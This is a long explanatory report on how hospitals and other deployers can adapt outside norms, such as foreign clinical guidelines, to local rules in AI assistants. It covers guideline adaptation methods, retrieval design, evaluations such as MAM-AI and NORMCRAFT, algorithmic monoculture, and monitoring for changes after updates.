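The formula assumes that about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk have the disease. Statisticians call such a model calibrated, and a model calibrated in one country may not be in another. Vickers and colleagues describe a British comparison of two tools for predicting heart disease. QRISK is based on a UK population, while the older Framingham model comes from a town in Massachusetts. At one widely used threshold, using Framingham in Britain was no better than treating nobody.

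Poor calibration can do more damage than a borrowed threshold. Suppose the second hospital in the worked example, for which *B* is 9, keeps its own 10% threshold but buys a tool that overestimates everyone's risk by a factor of two. The 600 people at 5% appear to be at 10%, so the hospital treats all 1,000 people. Its net gain falls from 575 to 275, which is worse than the 450 it would get by using the other hospital's threshold with accurate risks. Staff should therefore compare predicted risks with what happened to local patients before they adjust any threshold.

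Preventive treatment needs a different calculation, because the "disease" is an event that has not happened yet. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the usual formula can then count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. They propose treating when the patient's risk of the event without treatment exceeds:

$$M_t=\frac{v\,h}{R}$$

In this formula, *h* is the chance that the treatment causes serious harm, *R* is the share of events it prevents, and *v* is how bad the patient considers that harm compared with the event. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of blood clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who considers a serious bleed as bad as a clot should take the drug if their risk of a clot is at least 8%. For a patient who considers the bleed half as bad, the threshold is 4%. Even a carefully chosen hospital-wide threshold will therefore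 be wrong for some patients.

The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to include. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* allows for medical, financial and psychological costs, as well as the opportunity cost of the resources used. These fall on different people. A needless biopsy hurts the patient, takes up the surgeon's time and costs the insurer money, while a missed cancer harms mainly the patient and the family. Vickers and colleagues describe a urologist who leaves money out of his threshold, and they accept that another doctor might include it.

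One partial answer is to set two thresholds. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward that doctors recommend treatment above the higher threshold, advise against it below the lower one, and follow the patient's preferences in between. A hospital could find its own two thresholds by doing the calculation once with the patients' costs and once with the insurer's. If both calculations favour treatment, or both oppose it, nobody has to decide whose costs count. For patients in between, someone with the authority has to make that decision.

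## Deciding whether to keep, adapt or replace an outside norm

Once the hospital in Lille confirms that its assistant follows an American norm, it has to decide whether to keep, adapt or replace that norm. It could keep the preference for CT, make the assistant follow the French guide, or write its own rule, such as MRI by day and CT at night if nobody is on duty to run the MRI scanner. Every row marked "conflicts" in the inventory needs a decision of this kind.

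### Five questions, in order

A legally binding local rule usually settles whether to keep, adapt or replace an outside norm. The French advice to favour MRI "as far as possible" leaves the hospital some discretion, so the staff have to look beyond that advice to decide.

They should next ask whether the evidence behind the outside norm holds for their own patients. *Strengthening countries’ capacities to adopt and adapt evidence-based guidelines* (2023), a handbook from the World Health Organization's European office, explains that a treatment's relative effect often carries over from one country to another. But the illness may be more common in one country than in the other. A drug that prevents a quarter of strokes would prevent 50 strokes per 1,000 patients in a country where 200 would otherwise have one, but only 5 in a country where 20 would. If its side effects are equally common in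 both, the drug could be worth taking in the first country but not in the second.

A norm backed by sound evidence may still depend on a drug, a scanner or a specialist that the deployer doesn't have. *Contextual differences considered in the Tunisian ADOLOPMENT of the European guidelines* (Kahale, Ouertatani and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Tunisian panel adapted European advice on breast cancer screening. The panel dropped three of the nine questions because they concerned tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional X-ray that Tunisia does not use for screening. Similarly, a rule that removes online posts on slight suspicion may be tolerable on a platform where users can appeal to a person within a day, but much harsher on one that has no appeals.

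Even if the norm passes these tests, people may weigh the outcomes differently, which changes the right threshold on the same evidence. The European guideline had rated overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) as critical to the decision, but the Tunisian panel rated it as only important. Tunisia has no organised screening programme, so the panel considered the individual woman's position instead of the whole population's.

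The last question is who has the authority to decide, because the earlier answers show what kind of decision remains. A pharmacist can confirm that a drug is unavailable, but shouldn't decide alone how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. Although this question comes last, the deployer should know before starting who will approve the result. WHO advises guideline developers to begin with an assigned mandate or another documented reason for the work, and to have a formal process for approving the result.

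### How guideline bodies adapt each other's work

A deployer deciding whether to keep, adapt or replace an outside norm can borrow procedures from guideline bodies. *Guideline adaptation* introduced one such procedure, ADAPTE, to reduce duplicated effort. Organisers first choose a topic and recruit people. They then find existing guidelines, assess their quality and judge whether each recommendation would be acceptable and workable locally. Finally, outside reviewers comment and the organisers plan for updates. *How to Adapt Guidelines to Practice Settings*, from the US healthcare research agency AHRQ, describes the full process as better suited to large systems, though smaller practices can use parts of it.

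GRADE-ADOLOPMENT is a method for adopting, adapting or developing guideline recommendations. It builds on GRADE, a widely used method for rating evidence and writing recommendations. A panel starts with the questions that matter locally, then looks for guidelines that address them, so one project may draw on several sources. For each question, the panel fills in an evidence-to-decision table, with rows for benefits and harms, certainty of the evidence, patients' values, cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility. It adds local evidence to each row and decides whether it agrees with the original judgement. It then adopts the recommendation, adapts it or writes a new one.

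The table also records the reasons for a decision, so a hospital that rejected an outside norm only because of a drug's price knows to reconsider when the price falls. *GRADE guidance 39* (Klugar, Lotfi and colleagues, 2024) urges panels to publish their tables so that others can build on them.

Neither procedure produces something that software can run. WHO's SMART Guidelines go further towards that by turning global recommendations into structured content for digital health systems. *Localizing WHO SMART guidelines-Digital Adaptation Kits (DAKs) for country impact* (Muliokela, Nkangu and colleagues, 2026) describes the kits that countries receive. Each has a main document and four annexes, which define the data items, decision logic, monitoring indicators and software requirements.

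A national team compares every item in a kit with national protocols, then adopts, modifies or removes it. The team also adds any items that are missing. Changing "pelvic exam" to the national term "pelvic assessment" would count as a modification. The team records these decisions in a log, which health authorities approve before developers build anything. Cameroon added items on malaria to the antenatal kit. The work was slow, partly because the kits contain so many data items. Studies of whether the localised systems improve care are still under way.

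A deployer with hundreds of conflicts can't convene a panel for each. *Standardizing the management of cardiovascular diseases in the primary health care setting* describes a Pakistani project in which senior cardiologists first marked each recommendation "adopt", "adapt" or "exclude" and settled differences by discussion. Only those marked "adapt" needed the longer process.

### From Singapore to Tunisia

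Tunisia adapted its first national guideline on autism in children and adolescents from Singapore's. Ayoub, Ben Abid and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Development and contextual adaptation of the first national clinical practice guideline*. They used the ADAPTE method and assessed the quality of five existing guidelines. Britain's NICE guideline scored highest overall, with 92% against 83% for Singapore's, but they chose Singapore's because it was newer and was a single document, whereas NICE's advice was split between guidelines from 2011 and 2013. These reasons are sensible but have little to do with whether Singapore resembles Tunisia. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that Singapore is richer and say this made systematic adaptation necessary.

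The team adapting Singapore's guideline for Tunisia checked each recommendation against Tunisia's supply of specialists, approved drugs, validated tests and school system. Of the 183 statements in the final guideline, 157 (85.8%) came from Singapore's unchanged, 20 were adapted and 6 were new.

Most of the reported changes concern what is available in Tunisia and how its institutions work. The adapted advice on medication keeps risperidone as a short-term option for irritability or hyperactivity but omits aripiprazole because of its availability and regulatory status. The panel replaced references to screening tools specific to Singapore, rewrote two statements on education and added one on Tunisia's framework for inclusive schooling. It added individualised education plans to another statement after a reviewer from the Ministry of Education commented on the draft. A new warning about screen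 exposure looks more like a general update, since it doesn't seem specific to Tunisia.

An assistant in Tunis that still used Singapore's guideline would therefore be right most of the time, but it would keep suggesting aripiprazole. Staff looking for divergent cases should start with the 26 adapted or new statements.

Ayoub and colleagues attribute the high share of unchanged statements to careful appraisal and to advice that suited Tunisia. Another possibility is that people who start from a finished text tend to leave it alone. WHO warns that showing a panel the original judgements saves time but may limit discussion, especially among newcomers.

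In *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, Darzi, Harfouche and colleagues (2017) did not show their panel the American recommendations until it had written its own for the Eastern Mediterranean, and that panel changed much more.

| Adaptation | What the panel saw of the source | Result | Main reasons for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, Singapore to Tunisia (Ayoub and colleagues) | The recommendations | 157 of 183 statements unchanged | Drug availability, local tests, schools |
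| Breast screening, Europe to Tunisia (Kahale and colleagues) | The judgements on each criterion, but not the recommendation | 5 of 6 recommendations unchanged | Equity, feasibility |
| Rheumatoid arthritis, United States to Eastern Mediterranean (Darzi and colleagues) | Evidence only | 5 of 8 recommendations weakened from strong to conditional | Cost, equity |

Three projects on different diseases can't show that seeing the source made the difference. The cost of arthritis drugs may explain much of the third result, and that panel included the chair of the American guideline, who knew what it recommended. As an easy precaution, a deployer could still ask some reviewers to state their own view before they see the outside norm.

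An AI system could easily lose most of the arthritis panel's changes by reporting both strong and conditional recommendations as "recommended." A strong recommendation is meant for nearly all patients, while a conditional one depends more on circumstances and preferences.

The breast screening panel changed at least two judgements behind every recommendation it kept. Tunisia and Europe therefore give the same advice for partly different reasons, and new evidence could lead them to different conclusions.

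### When local practice falls short of local rules

An outside norm may also serve people better than what local professionals currently do. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared doctors' answers to 507 clinical scenarios written by Kenyan nurses with answers from five models. Six Kenyan family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each one. On alignment with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also did well on regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, where the best model, o3, averaged 4.86 and the doctors 4.33.

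This result doesn't show that the models' default norms suit Kenya. The researchers prompted each model to act as a Kenyan professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate. They did not select scenarios on which Kenyan and foreign guidelines disagree. The scoring criterion referred to "established medical guidelines and evidence", so an answer based on a good foreign guideline could score well.

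The comparison favoured the models in other ways. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse who already knew the basics, and did not know what the scorers would look for. Their median answer was 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. These differences may have revealed which answers came from models, and they made it easier for models to avoid omissions. Agreement between the scorers was mostly slight to moderate. The paper states that the two tasks were not equivalent and that some answers may have scored low because they sensibly allowed for scarce resources.

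The doctors' scores are still a reason not to treat local practice as the local rule. A hospital that trained its assistant to imitate its own doctors would copy their omissions as well as their knowledge of local conditions. WHO insists that adaptation should rest on local evidence "and not on how things currently are being done", but this can be difficult. When Cameroon adapted the WHO kit, it lacked comprehensive antenatal guidance, so its team relied on clinic registers, which record what staff do.

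When people don't follow a written rule, the deployer should find out why. If doctors skip a recommended test because the laboratory is closed at weekends, the rule assumes a weekend service that the hospital lacks. If they skip it out of habit, the rule should stand. If they have good medical reasons, the profession should reconsider the rule.

Following local rules doesn't guarantee safe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used such a tool in 2024. The tool's advice on managing patients matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. The tool also helped remove a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters. A deployer that measured only agreement with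 local guidelines would have missed both the harm and the benefit.

### Common standards or local variation

Few countries can run their own trials on every treatment, and common standards let them use everyone's evidence. Common standards also make records comparable and save work. Kahale and colleagues finished their adaptation in three months, partly because the European team shared its evidence reviews and files. Somebody has to justify and maintain each local variation.

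Local variation can make a norm fit better, and people may be more willing to accept rules that their own institutions have examined. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than its popularity suggests. Darzi and colleagues describe the idea that adaptation improves uptake as a hypothesis.

Variation also makes it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10% chance of choosing a bad threshold. On average one hospital gets it wrong, whether they choose separately or share one choice. But all ten will almost never be wrong together if they choose independently, while a shared choice makes them all wrong one time in ten. If pooling their expertise cut the chance of error to 2%, sharing would reduce the average harm but still leave a 2% chance that all ten are wrong.

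Computer scientists study this problem as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shared algorithm works better in normal conditions but fails everywhere after an unexpected change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture carries risks even without such a change. In their model, each firm ranks job applicants by its own judgement or by a common algorithm. Even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm, hiring can be worse overall if every firm uses it, because the firms all make the same mistakes.

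Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased it. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model. They did not test shared knowledge bases, but the mixed results suggest that local adaptation could matter there too.

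Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken, at least in hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, and sharing a ranking among firms changes only which ten. A single system may also make discrimination easier to detect, because its ranking directly determines the outcomes.

Hedden and Raghavan's first reply works for donated kidneys, whose number is fixed, but much less well for most of the norms in a knowledge base. They accept that firms with fixed cut-off scores would hire more people if they used separate systems, but object that this assumes extra jobs. In medicine and content moderation, no quota limits how many people can take a statin or how many posts a platform can carry. A patient just below a shared threshold gets the same refusal at every hospital, and a second opinion adds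 nothing. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the threshold is right, since separate thresholds would also lead to some needless treatment.

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection more convincing: a single system loses information and explores too little. In stroke imaging, for example, researchers could compare CT with MRI because hospitals had made different choices, and Lausanne could learn from its switch because it had previously used the other method. If every assistant steered every hospital towards CT, researchers would soon have little to compare. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that one system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

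Much of the conflict disappears if organisations share the evidence and make the judgements locally. *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, on lung disease in cattle, takes this approach. It gives the absolute effects of treatments so that users can apply their own thresholds, and invites them to adapt its judgements to local costs and drug resistance. Neighbouring countries with similar conditions could also share the work of adapting a guideline, and even distant countries sometimes do. *Recommendations for Stress Ulcer Prophylaxis in Critically Ill Adults* is a joint adaptation for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Nordic countries. A flawed evidence review would still mislead everyone who used it, but making judgements locally leaves more room for someone to notice the flaw.

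### Whose norm counts as local

"Local" may refer to the ministry, the hospital, the profession or the patients, and these groups often disagree. In Lille, the health authority might favour MRI while the hospital wants to keep its scanner free for other patients. The neurologists might care most about speed, and patients about avoiding disability. Replacing an American norm with "the French one" doesn't settle which of these priorities should come first.

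Patients usually have the least say. Autistic people took no part in defining the scope of Tunisia's guideline, writing its recommendations or adapting them. One autistic service user and that person's parents or caregivers commented on the draft as part of a review group of 17. Ayoub and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan to involve autistic people earlier next time. Their limited role could matter for the advice on risperidone, which may calm a child but can cause weight gain and sedation. A teacher, a parent and the child could reasonably disagree about whether the calming effect is worth those side effects.

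WHO recommends giving patients or members of the public a vote on the panel. Its example panel has one such representative alongside ten specialists and other members. WHO also distinguishes four levels of involvement, from receiving information to working as an equal member of the team. The Tunisian reviewers were closer to the bottom level.

Missing data makes the imbalance worse. Darzi and colleagues found 16 relevant studies of what arthritis patients value, but none from the Eastern Mediterranean, and no regional studies of costs. The panel of rheumatologists, methodologists and a nurse filled the gap with its own opinions, which were local but didn't come from patients. A short survey of the hospital's own patients might have been a better guide to what they value.

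A deployer can reduce such disputes by giving each question to the people best placed to answer it. Clinicians and statisticians can judge the evidence, managers can say what equipment and staff are available, and patients can say which outcomes matter most. One named body then approves the result and records any dissent. An outside norm that passes this process becomes a local rule, as 157 statements from Singapore did in Tunisia. The inventory should then show the new issuing body.

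If patients still differ among themselves, the rule may have to leave the choice open. The Tunisian breast screening panel did this for extra ultrasound scans in women with dense breasts. It changed "conditional against" to "conditional for either", though its reasons were equity and feasibility. An assistant that follows that rule has to explain both options to the woman's doctor instead of picking one.

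## Making the system follow local rules

If the hospital in Lille decides to keep the French preference for MRI, its assistant still has to apply that preference. Clinicians will keep typing "Which scan first for a suspected stroke?" without mentioning France, and most of the stroke guidance in the collection may still be American.

### Searching local rules first

The system could handle the question in five steps:

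1. Remove passages whose scope labels rule them out, such as expired guidance or advice for other patients. The system takes the country from the hospital's settings, because the question doesn't give one.
2. Search the local rules. This finds the HAS advice to favour MRI as far as possible.
3. Search outside sources only if the local rules leave a gap or the inventory marks the topic as a conflict. The first stroke scan is marked "conflicts", so the system also fetches the American commentary.
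4. If the rules differ, follow a written order of precedence and tell the user about the difference. The assistant recommends MRI, cites HAS, and adds that the American commentary generally favours CT.
5. If the search finds no local rule, give the outside rule and say whose it is.

Lille's order of precedence might put binding law first, followed by the hospital's own approved protocols, HAS, European bodies, and everyone else. Ordinary software should apply this order, since a language model left to choose may favour a source because of its name.

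Telling the user that a local rule differs from other guidance matters most when the local rule may be outdated. For a patient who collapsed in front of witnesses 12 hours ago, the assistant would give the French limit of 9 hours for thrombolysis. If it also mentions that newer American guidance describes treating selected patients up to 24 hours, a neurologist can use the scan to decide whether to follow the French limit. Users would soon stop reading a note that appeared under every answer, so the hospital should reserve these notes for differences that could change the treatment.

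In the fifth step, the assistant should say that it found no French rule, not that France has none, because the search may have missed one. It will often need to say this. *When Documents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of American transplant centres' handbooks, reports an overall absence rate of 96.2% and concludes that most handbooks cover only a narrow part of what patients ask. An assistant limited to one centre's handbook would therefore leave most questions unanswered. But the centres' advice often differs, so an assistant that fills a gap from another centre's handbook may also import that centre's preferences.

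The filter works best before the system ranks the passages. If there are fifteen American passages, three French ones and room for five, a system that picks the top five and then removes the American ones may have nothing left. A system that filters first keeps all three French passages. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that stores each document's jurisdiction, issuer and effective date in separate fields and filters on them before ranking. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes an assistant that filters after an initial search. To reduce the risk of losing the right passages, it fetches many more candidates than it needs.

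### Six options compared

Together, the five steps put a local layer over a shared collection. A deployer has five other options and can combine several of them.

| Option | Main cost | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the rule in the prompt | Almost none | Weak | The model knows the title but not the contents |
| Attach the whole local document | Longer prompts and slower answers | Strong, if staff know which document applies | The model misses the relevant passage |
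| Filter the collection | Accurate scope labels | Keeps outside passages out, but leaves the model default in place | The filter removes evidence the answer needed |
| Re-rank the results | Labels or training examples | Moderate, since outside passages can still get through | The ranking improves but the answers don't |
| Put a local layer over the shared collection | Writing and updating the local rules | Strong wherever a local rule exists | A lapsed local rule takes priority |
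| Fine-tune the model | Training examples, and new training when rules change | Uncertain | The model keeps applying an old rule |

Naming the guideline is easy but does little. Attaching the document works far better, as the neuroradiology tests showed. This is sensible for a department with one or two guidelines, but a hospital with hundreds would again have a search problem, because it would first have to find the guideline that applies to each question.

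A filter alone can fall short for the same reason that deleting the American passages can. The knowledge base also needs French passages that answer the same questions.

Re-ranking uses jurisdiction as one factor among several, so an American paragraph that closely matches the question can still come first. Re-ranking is therefore useful for preferences but too weak for binding rules. Fine-tuning is the hardest option to reverse. If HAS extended its time limit for thrombolysis, staff could replace a passage in the knowledge base in minutes, but a model trained on the old limit would need new examples, retraining and further tests.

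For Lille, the local layer with a filter in front of it looks like the best main option. The hospital would maintain a few hundred approved passages and leave the rest to the vendor. A maintainer could also supply ready-made layers as policy packs for each country. For the few rules where a mistake could kill someone, the system could insert the approved text into the prompt whenever the topic comes up, without relying on the search.

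### An assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

Showing that local documents improve answers is surprisingly hard. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant released in June 2026 for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania. Facilities there don't have reliable internet, so the assistant runs entirely on an Android device. It searches 87 documents, split into 63,650 passages, and gives the best three to Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. The answers cite the passages they draw on.

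Most of the listed sources come from outside Tanzania. They include WHO, Britain's NICE, British and American professional bodies, and field manuals for places with few resources. The local material consists of rules on what midwives may do, competency standards, training curricula and service standards. Some of these may contain clinical advice, but the list includes no national treatment guideline or drug formulary. The prompt partly makes up for this by telling the model to prefer treatments that are available and affordable in Zanzibar, and to remind the nurse to check any drug against the local formulary.

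Retrieval made the answers worse on average. Ren used HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians, on which a perfect answer scores 1. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for the 33-billion-parameter model. Models of about 33 billion parameters scored 0.26 to 0.27 without retrieval, so a drop of 0.10 is more than a third. On 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, the smaller model's answers contained 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it.

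Ren suggests that a large model can already produce most of the answer without the passages, so they mainly interfere. The small model could benefit more from them but tends to repeat whatever it receives. When a question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the search found a passage on treatment and the answer listed several drugs. When the question used the medical term for the same condition, hyperemesis gravidarum, the search returned a definition, a study exercise and a general passage on management. The answer included no specific drug, only "an antiemetic".

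Better retrieval did not solve the problem. With a new embedding model, 39.6% of the passages retrieved for the Kenyan cases were useful, up from 27.0%, but the answers still contained about 12.5% of the key facts under the prompt used in that test. Two specially trained re-rankers did not improve the answers either, and the released system does not include them.

Ren kept retrieval anyway, because a nurse can check a cited answer against its source, and because the documents may contain a local protocol or dose that the model doesn't know. The first reason doesn't depend on the scores. The second is plausible, but these benchmarks could hardly have confirmed it. The question set described in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) combines 25,949 items from seven existing sources that were not designed around Zanzibar's protocols. If a local dose differed from the one in the scoring criteria,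 an answer giving the correct local dose could lose marks. The separate retrieval test grades whether a passage answers the question, so a British passage can get full marks whether or not it applies in Zanzibar.

A fair test would need questions on which Zanzibar's rules differ from the model's default. Retrieval could be worthwhile even if such questions are rare. Suppose it lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary questions and raises it by 50 points on those where the local rule differs. Retrieval then improves overall accuracy if more than about 4% of questions are of the second kind. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 points, as it might with a larger model, the threshold is about 17%. Neither figure comes from MAM-AI, and nobody has measured the actual share in Zanzibar.

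The evidence has other limits. Delayed funding prevented a planned field study, so no nurse-midwife has tested the system in practice. Language models scored the answers. The system also works only in English, although its users speak Swahili.

MAM-AI also lacks an order of precedence for its sources. Ren found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting advice. One field manual advises repeating a dose of emergency contraception if the woman vomits within three hours, while WHO gives a limit of two hours for the same pills. Ranking WHO first would settle that case but not the question of when active labour begins, because one WHO document sets the threshold at 4 cm of dilatation and another at 5 cm. An order of precedence therefore needs dates and a record of which document replaces which, as well as a ranking of organizations. Ren leaves open whether the system should prefer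 the local or newest source, show both, or flag the conflict, and wants clinicians to help decide.

### Retrieving social norms

Unlike clinical guidelines, social norms have no issuing body. The people who write down for an AI system whether to take off your shoes at a friend's house, or how to refuse a second helping, therefore have much more freedom. Three research projects have tried to supply such norms to language models.

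*ValuesRAG* (Seo, Yuan and Bu, 2025) uses the World Values Survey, in which 97,221 people answered questions written by experts. A language model summarised each respondent's values in a paragraph. To predict how a new person would answer a question, the system finds respondents of similar age, country, education and religion, and gives the model three of their summaries.

They tested this on six other surveys, covering Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. GPT-4o mini predicted 62.0% of answers correctly on average, compared with 57.6% when the prompt only described the person and 49.7% when it gave no such information. The test recorded only which side of the scale's midpoint each answer fell on, so random guessing would score 50%. The improvement appeared in all six surveys but was modest.

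The retrieved text describes opinions, which are not rules. If most people in a region disapprove of divorce, a court there still has to apply the law on divorce. A doctor can't learn what a particular patient wants from the opinions of three similar people, but can ask the patient. Seo and colleagues warn that matching people by demographics risks profiling and stereotypes, especially in public policy or persuasion.

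A person's account of a quarrel is long and concrete, while the relevant rule may be one abstract sentence, so their vectors can be far apart and a search can miss the rule. *IREA* (Han, Yeom and Kim, 2026) addresses this by having a model rewrite both the account and the rule as a situation and a behaviour before comparing them. On Scruples, a set of everyday moral dilemmas, this put the right rule among the top ten results for 65.5% of stories, up from 49.1% with plain search. On NormAd, a set of etiquette stories from different countries, the figure rose from 71.0% to 91.1%.

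The judgments also improved, though unevenly. When GPT-4o mini was given the top-ranked rule, its accuracy on NormAd rose from 80.1% to 95.3%. On Scruples, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to only 71.8% with one rule, and to 78.0% with five.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rules for Scruples, one for each story, so they did not come from American crowdworkers or from any community. A deployer using these rules would mostly be replacing its own model's default with another model's. The collection also makes the search look better than it would be in practice, because every story has a rule written to fit it.

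Han and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 2,000 rules derived from a separate dataset, based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two smaller models still improved, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.4% with one retrieved rule and reached only 72.0% with ten. As in Zanzibar, retrieval helped least where the model was already fairly good. IREA's two fields also don't record whose rule it is, so a deployer would have to filter by country separately.

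*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) trains one model to write the relevant norms and passes them to a second model, which answers the user. Its 610 norms, covering 124 countries and regions, come from an existing collection built on the NormAd and CultureAtlas datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training scenarios around these norms. IREA's tests also use NormAd, so a mistake in NormAd about one country's customs could affect both projects.

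The main measure was the share of answers that included at least one claim matching the reference norm. On 483 questions from the SafeWorld benchmark, this share rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. On CultureBank, whose reference norms come from TikTok and Reddit, it rose only from 81.3% to 81.6%, although a larger share of the claims matched. In a smaller SafeWorld test, two people scored 50 answers from each system without knowing which system had produced them. NORMCRAFT scored 73%, while the same norm-writing model without the training scored 75% with three examples in its prompt. The difference is too small to mean much, but a deployer should try a few good examples before paying for fine-tuning.

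Zhang and colleagues also tried plain retrieval, giving the answering model three statements from NORMCRAFT's training data. On CultureBank, the share of answers with a matching claim fell from 81.3% to between 45% and 50%, even though the prompt warned that the retrieved text "may describe a different country, group or situation" and told the model to use it only where it applied. The 2,016 statements covered 124 countries and regions, or about 16 each, so the closest match probably often came from the wrong place. Filtering out other countries' statements would be safer, even if it sometimes left the model without any statements.

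### When the repairs fail

A system that searches local rules first will also give priority to local rules that have expired. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* includes a question about a 2023 municipal guideline that expired in May 2025, after which a separate 2024 document applied. The expired text would still match the question as well as before. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave seven models a superseded edition of a clinical reference, every model did worse than with no document. The revised edition raised scores by an average of 15.0 percentage points. The system should therefore check the rules' dates each time it answers. If the only local rule has expired, it should treat the topic as a gap in the local rules and tell the user.

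A filter can also remove too much. If Lille kept only documents issued in France, it would lose the European stroke plan, which also covers France. The filter should test where a document applies rather than where it was issued. The system also has to turn the filter off when a clinician asks how French and American advice differ. The assistant in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* turns its filter off for comparisons.

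Missing or doubtful labels cause a similar problem, since a strict filter would discard a useful passage just because software couldn't read its date. The system in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* enforces a label only when confidence in the label is high enough. Lille could keep passages with missing or doubtful labels but never let them outrank a clearly labelled local rule.

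If the settings don't specify a country, the system may guess one from the user's name or language. NORMCRAFT's prompt forbids this and states that a location doesn't reveal what everyone there believes. When a question names no place, the prompt calls for two or three possibilities, each tied to a named country or group. A hospital has less need to guess, because its location usually determines which clinical rules apply. For example, a Belgian patient in Lille gets care under French guidance, and staff can ask about that patient's own wishes.

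Finally, the model may have the right local text and still not follow it. To measure this, Ren gave models passages already known to answer each of 2,989 questions. Gemma 4 E4B contradicted the passages in about 1.5% of its answers, and Gemma 3n E4B, a model of similar size, did so in about 3%. Gemma 3n gave fuller answers to the Kenyan cases, but when both models had the same prompt, a grading model flagged 11 of its answers as dangerous and only one of Gemma 4's, so Ren chose Gemma 4. The test did not separate out questions where the passage opposes the model's default, and contradiction rates could be much higher on those.

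A model can also accept a rule but misapply it. In one of IREA's examples, the search found the right rule, which advises taking time before committing to marriage, but the model judged that a person who wanted to wait was in the wrong.

When a local rule sets a threshold, ordinary software can catch many of these failures by comparing the number in the answer with the number in the rule. Value judgments are harder to check automatically. For the few questions that matter most, the assistant in Lille could show the HAS recommendation word for word above its own answer, so clinicians would see the French rule even if the answer didn't follow it.

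## Monitoring a system whose sources keep changing

The assistant in Lille may pass every test today and fail some next month, because the vendor can add guidelines to the collection, HAS can revise its advice, and the developer can replace the model. The hospital makes none of these changes and may not hear about them, so its staff have to keep checking what the assistant does.

### What to record for each answer

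When a clinician questions an answer, staff need to know which passages the model was given. Asking the question again may not tell them. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for managing the documents that AI agents use, describes a test that repeated each of 50 queries on a synthetic collection of 1,060 documents. For 80% of the queries, a vector search with typical production settings returned different sets of documents across the repeats, although nobody had changed the collection. The system therefore has to save the passages when it answers.

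For the stroke question, an invented record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Passages the search returned, in order | American commentary on CT and MRI (1st), French guide (4th) |
| Issuing body and scope label of each | American Heart Association, United States; HAS, France |
| Version of each document | 2026 guideline; October 2025 guide |
| Versions of the model, prompt and search settings | Model updated 3 November; country filter off |
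| Answer, and what the user did next | Recommended CT; clinician ordered MRI |

Staff could see from this record that the search found the French guide and that somebody had left the country filter off, so they would not waste time adding French documents to the collection. They would still need a swap test to confirm that the American passage determined the answer.

### Signals of a mismatch

An override is a user's decision to dismiss a system's recommendation or warning. Overrides are most useful when staff group them by the organization that issued the cited guidance. If clinicians reject 10% of the assistant's advice on stroke when it cites HAS and 45% when it cites an American guideline, staff should review the American passages. The comparison should stay within one topic, because one source may come up more often on harder questions.

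Complaints are rarer than overrides but usually include a reason. Both depend on someone noticing the problem, and a junior doctor who doesn't know the local rule won't notice it. Staff should therefore also track how often the system refers patients, raises flags or refuses to answer, and compare these rates before and after each update.

Suppose a vendor replaces its blood pressure guideline on 1 March. The hospital counts how often the assistant advised sending the patient to a specialist in the month before and the month after:

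| Questions about | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 60 of 500 (12.0%) | 95 of 500 (19.0%) | +7.0 points |
| Everything else | 90 of 1,500 (6.0%) | 96 of 1,500 (6.4%) | +0.4 points |

Chance alone would produce some change. An approximate 95% range for the true difference is:

$$(p_2-p_1)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

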